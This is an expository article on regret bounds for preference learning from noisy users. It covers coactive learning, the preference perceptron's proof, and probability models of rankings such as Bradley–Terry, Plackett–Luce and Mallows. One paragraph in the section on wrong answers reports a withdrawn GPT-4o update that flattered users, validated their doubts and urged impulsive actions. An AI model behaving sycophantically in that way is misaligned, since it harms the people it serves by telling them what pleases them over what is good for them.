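# Noisy users in preference learning: models of random rankings and bounds on expected regret

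## What the system sees, what the user wants and how regret is counted

Preference learning is the part of machine learning in which a system works out what a person wants from that person's comparisons, choices, rankings or corrections. Most people struggle to score a search result or a paragraph of text consistently, but can easily say which of two they prefer. The system therefore has to propose things the user would score highly without ever receiving a score. A regret bound is a proven limit on how much worse its proposals can be, over many rounds, than the best ones available. The simplest bounds cover only a deterministic user, whose answers follow from fixed preferences and always favor the better option. Real people are noisy users, who may answer differently when shown the same options twice. How much this noise weakens the guarantee depends on the form of the answers and the kind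 of mistake in them.

### One round of interaction

The interaction runs in rounds t = 1, 2, ..., T. In each round, the system receives a context xₜ, such as a search query or a request to a chatbot, and presents an option yₜ, or several options. The user responds, and the system updates its estimate of the user's preferences.

The user can answer in three ways. The first is to rank all the presented options, and *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives only such rankings. The second is to pick one option from a pair or a longer list. The third is to return ȳₜ, an improved version of yₜ that is usually not the best possible. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) models this third kind of answer. Its user searches only some of the possibilities, so ȳₜ is roughly the best option among those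 searched.

The feedback can come from ordinary use, so users don't have to fill in a questionnaire. In one example, a search engine shows a list, the user clicks the second and fourth documents, and the engine treats the same list with those two moved to the top as the improved version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) treats a writing assistant in much the same way. The model drafts an email, the user edits it because they need the email, and the edited text serves as the improved version. The paper models the edit as a draw from an unknown distribution that depends on the context and the draft.

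Web search is the classic use, because clicks provide feedback without extra effort from the user. In robot motion, a person improves the path that a robot arm proposes. The analysis in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) requires these changes to improve the path on average, but they need not be optimal. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes language-model training in the same terms, with the prompt as the context, the candidate responses as the options, and a user who indicates which of two responses is better.

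### Utility

The number U(x, y) stands for how good option y is for the user in context x. The system never sees it. Most of the theory assumes that this utility is linear:

U(x, y) = w∗ · φ(x, y)

Here φ turns a context and an option into a list of numbers, called features, and w∗ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The system knows φ but not w∗. In Shivaswamy and Joachims's account, the user does not know w∗ either and only acts on it. Learning a person's preferences then means estimating one vector, so what the system learns from one answer carries over to the next query.

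The model is fairly flexible because the features can be anything the system can compute. To score a ranked list of web pages, Shivaswamy and Joachims add up the features of the top five pages, dividing those of the page in position i by log(i + 1). The system can then find the list with the highest utility by sorting the pages, each by the weighted sum of its features, without trying every ordering. Some preferences still do not fit the model. In *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2011), an earlier and shorter version of the work, simulated users based their feedback on human relevance labels that no linear function reproduced exactly, and the system's proposals never quite matched the best ones.

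In the example used throughout, the same question comes up in every round, and the system has three possible answers, A, B and C, with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. The optimal ranking, which orders the options from highest to lowest utility, is A, B, C. To write the utilities in linear form, we give each answer its own feature, so that φ(A) = (1, 0, 0), φ(B) = (0, 1, 0) and φ(C) = (0, 0, 1), and set w∗ = (1, 0.5, 0).

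### Regret

Let y∗ₜ be the option with the highest utility in round t. The regret of that round is the utility the user missed, and the average regret over T rounds is

REG(T) = (1/T) · Σₜ [U(xₜ, y∗ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

Cumulative regret is the same sum without the division by T. For systems that never learn anything, the example gives:

| Presented in every round | Average regret | Cumulative regret after 100 rounds |
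|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 50 |
| C | 1 | 100 |

Some papers report average regret and others report cumulative regret, which is T times the average. Average regret is at most c/√T, for some constant c, exactly when cumulative regret is at most c√T. If c = 2, the average is at most 0.2 and the total at most 20 after 100 rounds; after 10,000 rounds, the average is at most 0.02 and the total at most 200. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) gives the coactive guarantee as order √T and Shivaswamy and Joachims give it as order 1/√T, but these are the same result, stated first for cumulative regret and then for average regret. Researchers call cumulative regret sublinear when the average goes to zero, and linear when the total grows in proportion to T, which means the average stays above some positive constant however long the system runs.

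A low average regret limits the number of bad rounds, though it doesn't identify them. Each round in which the system presents B or C has a regret of at least 0.5, so an average regret of 0.02 means this happens in at most 4% of rounds.

Regret also depends on the benchmark. Shivaswamy and Joachims compare each proposal with the best option for that round's context. Liu and colleagues compare the whole run with the single option that would have done best if presented throughout, as is usual when utilities may change arbitrarily. In the example nothing changes, so the two benchmarks agree. Suppose instead that two options swap utilities of 1 and 0 every round. Presenting the better option each round gives a utility of 1 every time, while presenting the same option throughout gives 0.5 on average. Shivaswamy and Joachims can use the stricter benchmark because one w∗ governs all the rounds and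 the system sees the context before it proposes.

When a system shows two options at once, there are several ways to count regret. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) defines one regret as the mean of the two shortfalls and a "weak" regret as the smaller shortfall. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) also defines a "strong" regret as the larger shortfall, though it measures shortfalls by the probability of losing a comparison, not by utility. Measured in utility, showing A beside C gives a mean regret of 0.5, a weak regret of 0 and a strong regret of 1. Weak regret suits a user who takes the better option and ignores the other.

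### Expected regret

With a noisy user, regret is random. A wrong answer in round 3 changes the system's estimate, which changes the proposal in round 4, so two runs with the same user can end with very different regret. Expected regret is the average over all possible runs.

The average is over the user's random answers and any random choices the algorithm makes. Busa-Fekete and colleagues define it the same way. The preference perceptron, the main algorithm in *Coactive Learning*, makes no random choices, so its average is only over the answers. Each answer is drawn from a distribution that depends on the context and the presented option. The average does not cover the contexts, and the guarantee holds for any sequence of them. Misra and colleagues instead draw the contexts from a distribution and average over them too, so their guarantee is weaker for a user with unusual requests.

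*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) distinguishes expected regret, which compares a strategy with whichever option turned out best, from pseudo-regret, which compares it with the option that is best on average. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates the difference with K options that each give a loss of 0 or 1 in every round, decided by a fair coin toss. All strategies do equally well on average, so pseudo-regret is zero, but expected regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(½ T ln K) because the comparison is with the luckiest option. With a noisy user, the distinction matters only if the utilities themselves are random. If they are fixed and only the user's answers are random, the best option does not depend on luck and the two quantities are equal.

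Regret in individual runs can also differ widely from the expected regret. Suppose a system asks one question, receives an answer no better than a coin toss, and presents either A or C from then on. Its expected regret is 0.5, the same as always presenting B, but every run ends with a regret of 0 or 1. Anyone who cares about the individual user therefore wants a high-probability bound, which limits the regret in all but a small fraction of runs.

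### Three kinds of wrong answer

An answer is wrong when it places a worse option above a better one, or when the supposed improvement has lower utility than the original. Shivaswamy and Joachims measured how often this happens with clicks. Sixteen students each answered ten questions using Google, and five assessors judged the results the students had seen. The list inferred from the clicks was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The inferred preferences stayed accurate even for students who received Google's top ten in reverse order. The study was small and did not examine why answers were wrong, though the cause matters a good deal for what a bound can guarantee.

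Random error has no consistent direction. Suppose a user prefers A to B but picks A only 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 89.6% of the time, and more answers raise that rate further. Repetition works whenever the right answer is the more likely one. Probability models of rankings, such as the Plackett–Luce model, describe this kind of error.

Systematic bias pushes in the same direction every time, so repetition only makes the system more confident in the mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists typical cases from language-model training, where longer answers look more helpful and raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model "aimed to please the user" (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025), even validating doubts and urging impulsive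 actions. The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the main signal. A thumbs-up records what pleased the user at that moment, which can differ from what was good for them.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that less of the inconsistency in real data is harmless scatter than the standard models assume. In two datasets of human ratings, they found inconsistency with a definite direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of settings may simply have a weak preference, and that training on such answers is defensible. But they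 object that a random-utility model fits that person in the same way as someone who has no preference or someone who reacts to the wording.

A deliberately false answer comes from a user who knows the better option but reports otherwise to steer the system. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) separates this from noise by using a model in which a labeler can adopt false preferences and answer from them, with the usual random errors. A user with the utilities of the running example who consistently lies by ranking C, B, A produces the same data as an honest user whose utilities for A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 1. Whichever answer the system presents, its regrets for these two users add up to 1, so its expected regret is at least 0.5 for one or both of them. No algorithm can avoid this without some assumption about how often, or how badly, people answer wrongly. The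 same is true of a bias strong enough to reverse the ranking.

### What the learner observes

Regret bounds for noisy users borrow heavily from older problems, which differ in what the learner finds out after each round. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, it learns the payoff of the option it chose and nothing about the rest. With expert advice it learns the payoff of every option. Dueling bandits replace payoffs with a comparison between two options. Extending the comparison that Shivaswamy and Joachims draw, and leaving noise aside, the settings look like this for answers A, B and C:

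| Setting | The system presents | The system observes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | one option | the utility of every option | presents B, sees 1, 0.5 and 0 |
| Bandit | one option | the utility of that option | presents B, sees 0.5 |
| Dueling bandit | two options | which of them is better | presents B and C, learns that B wins |
| Full ranking | several options | their order | presents all three, sees A, B, C |
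| Coactive learning | one option | a better option that the user chose | presents B, receives A |

Only the expert and bandit settings reveal any utilities. In the others, the system cannot calculate its own regret, because different utilities can produce the same ranking. A reliable user would also rank A, B, C if the utilities were 1, 0.99 and 0, but the regret from always presenting B would then be 0.01 per round instead of 0.5.

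Comparisons can still be more informative than ratings. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) gives two examples with noisy yes-or-no answers. If every option is so good that a user asked to approve or reject it nearly always approves, ratings provide less information than comparisons. Ratings are the better source when one option is so far ahead that it wins nearly every comparison.

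Dueling bandits and coactive learning both yield information about two options per round, but they differ in who picks the second one. A dueling-bandit algorithm picks both, so it incurs regret whenever it shows a doubtful option to learn about it. In coactive learning, the user looks for alternatives, and only the option the system presented counts toward regret. This advantage depends on the user's ability to find something better. Shivaswamy and Joachims make that an explicit requirement with the alpha-informative condition, under which the user's answer must close at least a fraction alpha of the utility gap between the presented option and the best one.

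## The regret bound for a user who always improves the proposal

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, named coactive learning and proved that a simple algorithm, the preference perceptron, has an average regret of order 1/√T. Nearly all of the proof holds for any user. The user's reliability matters only in the last line, so it is easy to see how much wrong answers add to the regret.

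### When an improvement is large enough

A user's answers are strictly alpha-informative if, in every round,

U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ α · [U(xₜ, y∗ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

for some fixed α greater than 0 and at most 1. The left side is the gain, meaning the utility that the user's answer adds to the proposal. The bracket on the right is the regret of that round. With α = 1 the user returns a best option every time, and with α = 0.1 the user closes at least a tenth of the gap. The condition asks for a large improvement on a poor proposal and a small one on a good proposal. If the system has already presented the best option, the user only has to leave it alone.

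A user who always improves the proposal can still be a poor teacher if the improvements are small. In the running example, A, B and C have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and the user always moves up one place. Going from C to B closes half of the utility gap to A, and going from B to A closes all of the remaining gap, so this user is strictly alpha-informative with α = 0.5. If B had a utility of 0.01 instead, α would be 0.01, because the step from C to B would close only 1% of the gap.

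Few people meet the condition every time. To cover the rest, Shivaswamy and Joachims add a slack ξₜ, the amount by which an answer falls short:

U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ) = α · [U(xₜ, y∗ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)] − ξₜ

Every possible answer satisfies this equation for some value of ξₜ. With α = 0.5, the example gives:

| Presented | Returned | Gain | Required gain | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
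| C | A | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | A | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | C | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A | B | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The 2012 paper does not allow negative slack, so an unusually good answer counts as zero slack. Shivaswamy and Joachims allow it in their 2015 article, so good answers can offset bad ones. The slack also depends on the α we choose. Returning B for C has no slack at α = 0.5 but a slack of 0.5 at α = 1.

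### The preference perceptron

The algorithm keeps a list of weights w, one per feature, and starts with all of them at zero. Each round has three steps:

1. Present the option yₜ with the highest current score, wₜ · φ(xₜ, y).
2. Receive the user's answer ȳₜ.
3. Set wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ).

The update raises the weight of any feature that is stronger in the user's version and lowers the weight of any feature that is weaker. If the user returns the proposal unchanged, the weights stay the same. The name comes from the perceptron, a classic algorithm for sorting examples into classes. The perceptron takes the same kind of step but requires the correct label each time, while this update requires only an option better than the proposal.

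In the running example each answer has its own feature, so its weight is also its score. Suppose the user always returns A. In round 1 all three scores are zero, and we can assume the tie is broken in favor of C, the worst case. After the user returns A, the weights become (1, 0, −1). From round 2 onward A has the highest score, so the user returns it unchanged and the weights stay the same. Cumulative regret therefore stays at 1, and average regret after 100 rounds is 0.01.

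The user who moves up one place at a time needs one more round:

| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Presented | Returned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | C | B | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, −1 | B | A | 0.5 |
| 3 and later | 1, 0, −1 | A | A | 0 |

This problem is easy because the same question is asked repeatedly. A system that repeated the user's last answer would do equally well. Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that finding good algorithms is trivial whenever the number of contexts is finite and the user is strictly alpha-informative. Their bound is useful because it also holds when every round has a new context.

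### The proof in three steps

**The weights grow slowly.** Write ‖w‖ for the length of a vector w, and suppose that no feature vector φ(x, y) is longer than R. Expanding the square of the updated weights gives

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2wₜ · [φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ)] + ‖φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ)‖²

The middle term is 2(a − p), where a and p are the current scores of the user's answer and the proposal. It is zero or negative because the system proposed the option with the highest score. The last term is at most (2R)² = 4R², because two vectors of length R differ by at most 2R. Each round therefore adds at most 4R² to the squared length, so the weights v after T rounds satisfy ‖v‖ ≤ 2R√T. The bound grows with √T because each correction is at right angles to the current weights or partly opposed to them, whereas corrections that all pointed the same way could produce a length of 2RT.

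**The weights add up the user's gains.** Each update changes the product w · w∗ by w∗ · [φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ)], which is exactly the gain U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ). Since the weights start at zero,

v · w∗ = Σₜ [U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

The system cannot calculate this number because it has no access to w∗, but the equation still holds. In the table above, the final weights are (1, 0, −1) and w∗ is (1, 0.5, 0), so their dot product is 1, which equals the sum of the two gains of 0.5.

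**The two facts combine.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths. Hence

Σₜ [U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)] ≤ ‖w∗‖ · ‖v‖ ≤ 2R‖w∗‖√T

So far the proof has assumed nothing about the user. Whoever gives the answers, they cannot improve on the proposals by more than 2R‖w∗‖√T in total. For a user who answers at random or lies, this is true but useless, since the gains may be small or negative while the regret is large. To get from gains to regret, we replace each gain with α times the regret of the round, minus the slack. Dividing by αT then gives the bound:

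REG(T) ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σₜ ξₜ + 2R‖w∗‖ / (α√T)

If the user is strictly α-informative, no slack is positive and we can drop the slack term. Otherwise the term adds the average slack divided by α to the bound, and more rounds do not reduce it unless the average slack falls. For example, an average slack of 0.02 with α = 0.5 adds 0.04 however long the system runs. The same argument bounds expected regret when the user meets the condition only on average.

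### What the numbers mean

If R = ‖w∗‖ = 1, the user is strictly alpha-informative with α = 0.5, and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound on average regret is 2 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.04, so cumulative regret is at most 400. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

The regret in a single round cannot exceed 2R‖w∗‖, which is 2 here, so a bound of 0.04 is small. The bound equals 2R‖w∗‖ divided by α√T, so it is informative only when T exceeds 1/α². T must therefore exceed 4 rounds when α = 0.5, and 10,000 rounds when α = 0.01.

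The algorithm does not use α, which enters the proof only at the final substitution. The bound therefore holds for every α at once, with slack that depends on α, and we can choose the value that best describes the user afterwards. The step size does not need tuning either, because the weights start at zero, so doubling every update would double every score and leave the proposals unchanged.

A low α also tends to raise regret by less than the bound allows. In simulations on web-search and movie data, Shivaswamy and Joachims compared strictly α-informative users at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The bound for α = 0.1 is ten times the bound for α = 1, but the measured regrets differed by much less. The value of α sets only a minimum improvement, and many answers exceeded it.

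### Users who make small edits

Only the last line of the proof depends on the user, so the rest also works with other descriptions of a helpful user. In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) consider an expert who repairs a delivery route or a plan through a series of small edits. Each edit raises utility by at least κ, so Cₜ edits in a round raise it by at least κCₜ. Substituting this into the same inequality shows that the average number of edits per round is at most 2R‖w∗‖/(κ√T). With R = ‖w∗‖ = 1, κ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.2 edits per round. It limits how many edits the expert makes, but not how far the final route is from the best one.

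Route planning can also break the first step of the proof. Finding the route with the highest score can take too long, so the system may present a good route that isn't the best, and the user's version may then score higher under the current weights. In that case the middle term is positive and the weights can grow faster. Goetschalckx and colleagues avoid this by recording the whole series of edits and learning from the last version whose score under the current weights is lower than the proposal's.

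### Why no algorithm can do better in general

The rate 1/√T is the best possible without further assumptions, even if the user returns the best option every time. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a problem in which nothing the system learns in one round helps in later rounds. There are T features and two options, +1 and −1. Round t involves only feature t, and an option's utility is its value times that feature's weight. The system picks yₜ, and the user returns the opposite, −yₜ.

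These answers are consistent with a real preference. Let the weight of feature t in w∗ be −yₜ/√T. Then ‖w∗‖ = 1, the user's answer has utility 1/√T, and the proposal has utility −1/√T. The user is right in every round, so α = 1 with no slack, but the regret in each round is 2/√T. The upper bound for R = ‖w∗‖ = α = 1 is also 2/√T, so the bound is exact on this problem.

In this construction, w∗ depends on what the system presents. This is valid for a deterministic algorithm because its proposals can be worked out in advance. For randomized algorithms, a coin toss sets the sign of each weight instead. As Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, the better option is then independent of everything that came before, so even a randomized algorithm is wrong half the time. Its expected average regret is 1/√T.

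The individual losses in this problem become tiny as T grows. After 10,000 rounds, each correction is worth 0.02. A user who makes only edits worth at least κ = 0.1 would skip these corrections, so a stronger result is possible for such users. Goetschalckx and colleagues multiply each update by Cₜ, the number of edits the user made. The squared length of the weights then grows by at most 4R²Cₜ² per round, and their product with w∗ grows by at least κCₜ². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of all the Cₜ² is at most 4R²‖w∗‖²/κ², which does not depend on T. For κ = 0.1 and R = ‖w∗‖ = 1, the user makes at most 400 edits in total.

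### Batches, many features and other losses

A busy service may not be able to update after every answer. If it adds up the corrections and updates only once every k rounds, the slack term stays the same and the other term grows by a factor of √k. In the first step of the proof, the middle term is still zero or negative because all k proposals had the highest score under the same weights, but the combined correction can be as long as 2Rk. With T/k updates, the squared length is at most (T/k) · 4R²k² = 4R²kT. Updating every 10 rounds raises the 0.04 of the earlier calculation to about 0.13, and getting back to 0.04 takes 100,000 rounds. In the simulations by Shivaswamy and Joachims, batches of 10, 20 and 50 slowed learning considerably less than this.

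When only a few of many features matter, a version of the algorithm that multiplies the weights instead of adding to them has a smaller regret bound. It assumes that the true weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and it requires T to be known in advance. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each between −1 and 1, and the utility depends on just one. The feature vectors can then have length up to R = 100, so the ordinary bound is 200/(α√T). The multiplicative version's bound depends on the logarithm of the number of features instead of this length, and is about 19/(α√T).

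A user may mind one shortfall of 0.4 more than two of 0.2, but regret counts them as equal. A convex loss, such as the square of the shortfall, penalizes the single large one more. For convex losses whose slope is bounded, Shivaswamy and Joachims use steps that shrink as 1/√t and keep the weights within a fixed region. The excess loss still falls as 1/√T, but negative slack no longer offsets positive slack. In the original bound, an answer with slack −0.5 would cancel one with slack 0.5, which here counts in full.

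For a strongly convex loss, which curves at least as much as some fixed parabola, the rate improves to log(T)/T. Two researchers conjectured this in 2012 and proved it in 2015. Their algorithm also keeps a matrix of past corrections and takes shorter steps in directions it has already corrected many times. The bound grows in proportion to the number of features and contains the squares of the positive slacks, so a few very bad answers can dominate it. The theorem does not cover plain regret, which is not strongly convex.

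### When the number of features is fixed

The lower bound requires a new feature in every round. Real systems usually have a fixed number d of features, and in 2015 Shivaswamy and Joachims left open whether a better algorithm exists for that case. One does, and the answer came largely from research on inverse optimization, which infers a person's objective from their choices.

*Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) presents CoRectron, the algorithm most similar to the preference perceptron. It keeps the same running sum of corrections but multiplies it by the inverse of a matrix of past corrections before scoring the options. If the user always returns the best option, CoRectron's cumulative regret is of order d log T instead of √T. The method in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) had already achieved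 essentially the same rate, but it needs more computation per round.

The proof again relies on the proposal having the highest score and on Cauchy–Schwarz, but the user's reliability matters earlier. Write G for the sum of the gains and L for a quantity of order d log T. The argument first shows that

G² ≤ (λ‖w∗‖² + sum of the squared gains) · L

where λ is a constant set by the designer. If every gain lies between 0 and some maximum B, the sum of the squared gains is at most B · G. Then G² ≤ (λ‖w∗‖² + B · G) · L, which is possible only if G is of order L. A wrong answer spoils this, because a negative gain lowers G while its square still adds to the right side.

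Gollapudi and colleagues proved in 2021 that cumulative regret can stay below a limit that does not depend on T, but their limit is exponential in d log d. In *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, Sakaue (2026) proved that expected cumulative regret can stay below a constant times √d for every T, though the constant is about two million and the algorithm is not known to run in polynomial time. Gupta and colleagues reduced the limit to 13√d later the same year, with an efficient algorithm that makes no random choices. Both 2026 results assume R = ‖w∗‖ = 1. The coin-toss construction with d features shows that no algorithm can guarantee regret below √d once T is at least d.

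The result of Gupta and colleagues also applies to users who do not find the best option. It bounds the total gain as long as each answer is at least as good as the proposal, so the cumulative regret is at most 13√d/α for a strictly α-informative user. With 10 features, α = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the average regret is at most about 0.008, compared with a bound of 0.04 for the preference perceptron. The perceptron's bound is lower only when the number of rounds T is below about 42d.

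That guarantee does not cover answers worse than the proposal. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, covers them by bounding the total gain at order √d + d^(1/4) · √D, where D is the total utility by which the user's answers fall short of the best options.

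## Probability models of a user's rankings

The bounds so far measure a wrong answer by the utility it loses, so preferring the worst option to the best counts for much more than mixing up two nearly equal options. The utility lost to a noisy user therefore depends on which mistakes are common. A probability model describes this by assigning a probability to every possible answer. The models differ mainly in whether mistakes become rarer as the utility gap between the options grows.

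### Choosing between two options

The Bradley–Terry model describes a user who picks one of two options, i or j, with utilities uᵢ and uⱼ:

P(i over j) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / [exp(uᵢ/τ) + exp(uⱼ/τ)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ))

The temperature τ sets how random the answers are. In the running example, where A, B and C have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, a user with temperature 0.5 picks A over B 73.1% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 88.1% of the time. The error rate depends only on the gap divided by the temperature. Multiplying it by the gap gives the utility the user loses on average by choosing from that pair:

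| Utility gap | Error rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.134 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.119 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.036 |

The expected loss is at most about 0.28τ, which is 0.14 here, because once the gap is large, the probability of a mistake falls faster than the loss from a mistake grows.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Zermelo, who used it for chess in 1928, and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. It also shows that the formula follows from one assumption about behavior, that odds multiply. Our user prefers A to B at odds of 2.72 to 1, and B to C at the same odds. The odds for A over C must then be 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39 to 1, which gives the 88.1% above. The model therefore cannot describe a user who finds A and C unusually hard to compare because they are different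 kinds of answer.

### Noisy impressions of utility

A random utility model explains the mistakes. The user forms an impression of each option, equal to its utility plus random noise, and picks the option with the better impression. Thurstone proposed this in 1927 with normally distributed noise. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ for every option, then

P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / (σ√2))

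where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.574, this user also picks A over B 73.1% of the time, and picks A over C 89.1% of the time instead of 88.1%. As Hamilton and colleagues note, the two models usually give very similar fits. They differ more at large gaps. For a gap of 3, the Bradley–Terry user errs about once in 400 choices and the Thurstone user about once in 9,000.

Bradley–Terry is a random utility model whose noise follows a Gumbel distribution. The noise in an impression is close to normal if the impression is the average of many small stimuli, and typically approaches a Gumbel distribution if the impression is the strongest of many stimuli.

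A designer rarely knows the shape of the noise. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, show that a limit V on its variance is enough for a guarantee. They assume that the noise is independent, has the same distribution for every option, and is log-concave, a condition that both the normal and Gumbel distributions meet. The better of two options then wins with probability at least

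1/2 + min(1/3, gap / (2√(6V)))

For the Gumbel noise in our example, V is about 0.41, so the formula guarantees that A beats B at least 65.9% of the time. The actual rate is 73.1%.

When the noise differs between options, a larger gap in utility can produce more mistakes. Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, use normal noise with a separate standard deviation for each option. Suppose A's utility is 0.5 higher than B's and 1 higher than C's, and the standard deviation is 0.1 for A and B but 2 for C. The user almost never prefers B to A, but prefers C to A 31% of the time.

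### From pairs to full rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The user picks a favorite from all the options, then a favorite from those that remain, and continues until the ranking is complete. At each step, an option's chance is proportional to exp(u/τ). The probability of ranking the options in the order 1, 2, ..., n is therefore

P(1, 2, ..., n) = Πₖ exp(uₖ/τ) / [exp(uₖ/τ) + exp(uₖ₊₁/τ) + ... + exp(uₙ/τ)]

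where Πₖ means that we multiply the fractions for k = 1 to n.

At temperature 0.5, the exponentials for A, B and C are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The user ranks A first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665, B first with probability 0.245 and C first with probability 0.090. After A, the user picks B over C with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The correct ranking ABC therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Its probability is 0.987 at temperature 0.1 and 0.193 at temperature 5, close to the 1/6 of a uniformly random ranking. As the temperature approaches zero, the user becomes deterministic, and Liu and colleagues use this limit to model a user who always ranks by utility.

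In a Plackett–Luce ranking, the order of any two options follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so mistakes again become rarer as the gap between the two options grows. Sorting the options by impressions with Gumbel noise gives the same distribution of rankings.

The model also assumes that people rank from the top down. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (*Learning Rich Rankings*, 2023) point out that a user who starts at the bottom, repeatedly removing the worst option, generally produces a different distribution. If the chance of removing an option in the example is proportional to exp(−u/τ), ABC still has probability 0.486 and every pair still follows Bradley–Terry, but the user puts A first 70.2% of the time instead of 66.5%.

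Only the ratio of utility to temperature affects the rankings. A user with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1 produces the same distribution of rankings as a user with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 at temperature 0.5. Always presenting the second-best option, B, has a regret of 1 for the first user and 0.5 for the second, but the system cannot distinguish between them from any number of rankings.

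### Mistakes that ignore the size of the gap

The Mallows model starts from the optimal ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they put in the wrong order. If a ranking has d pairs in the wrong order, its probability is

P(ranking) = qᵈ / Z

where q is a factor between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, describe how a user might produce such rankings. The user judges every pair separately and gets each one right with the same probability p. If the judgments form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the user starts again. The factor is then q = (1 − p)/p. For q = 1/e, or about 0.368, p is 0.731 and the user has to start again about 20% of the time.

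An even simpler model has the user give the optimal ranking most of the time and otherwise choose one of the n! possible rankings at random. If the chance of a random answer is ε, the user gets any given pair wrong with probability ε/2. Setting ε = 0.616 makes ABC as likely as in the other two models:

| Ranking | Pairs in wrong order | Plackett–Luce, τ = 0.5 | Mallows, q = 1/e | Random answers, ε = 0.616 |
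|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| ACB | 1 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.103 |
| BAC | 1 | 0.216 | 0.179 | 0.103 |
| BCA | 2 | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.103 |
| CAB | 2 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.103 |
| CBA | 3 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.103 |

Plackett–Luce and Mallows give different probabilities only to the two rankings that start with B. Seshadri and colleagues explain that a Mallows ranking is also a series of choices from the top down, but each option's chance depends on how many better options are still available. When all three are available, the chances are in the ratio 1 : q : q², which for q = 1/e matches the Plackett–Luce ratio. The two models therefore agree on how often each option comes first. If B comes first, the Plackett–Luce user puts A ahead of C 88.1% of the time, because that model takes into account the gap of 1 between them. The Mallows user does so 73.1% of the time, because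 that model considers only that A is the better of the two.

Under Mallows, the user is less likely to reverse two items the farther apart they are in the optimal ranking, regardless of their utilities. The user reverses neighbors 26.9% of the time and reverses A and C 15.6% of the time. If B's utility were 0.99, the Mallows user would still reverse each neighboring pair 26.9% of the time. The Plackett–Luce user would reverse A and B 49.5% of the time, but B and C only 12.1% of the time.

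The random-answer user reverses each pair 30.8% of the time and ranks B and C first equally often. The expected loss from a pair is then gap × ε/2, which grows in proportion to the gap, without limit.

### Weaker assumptions about the user

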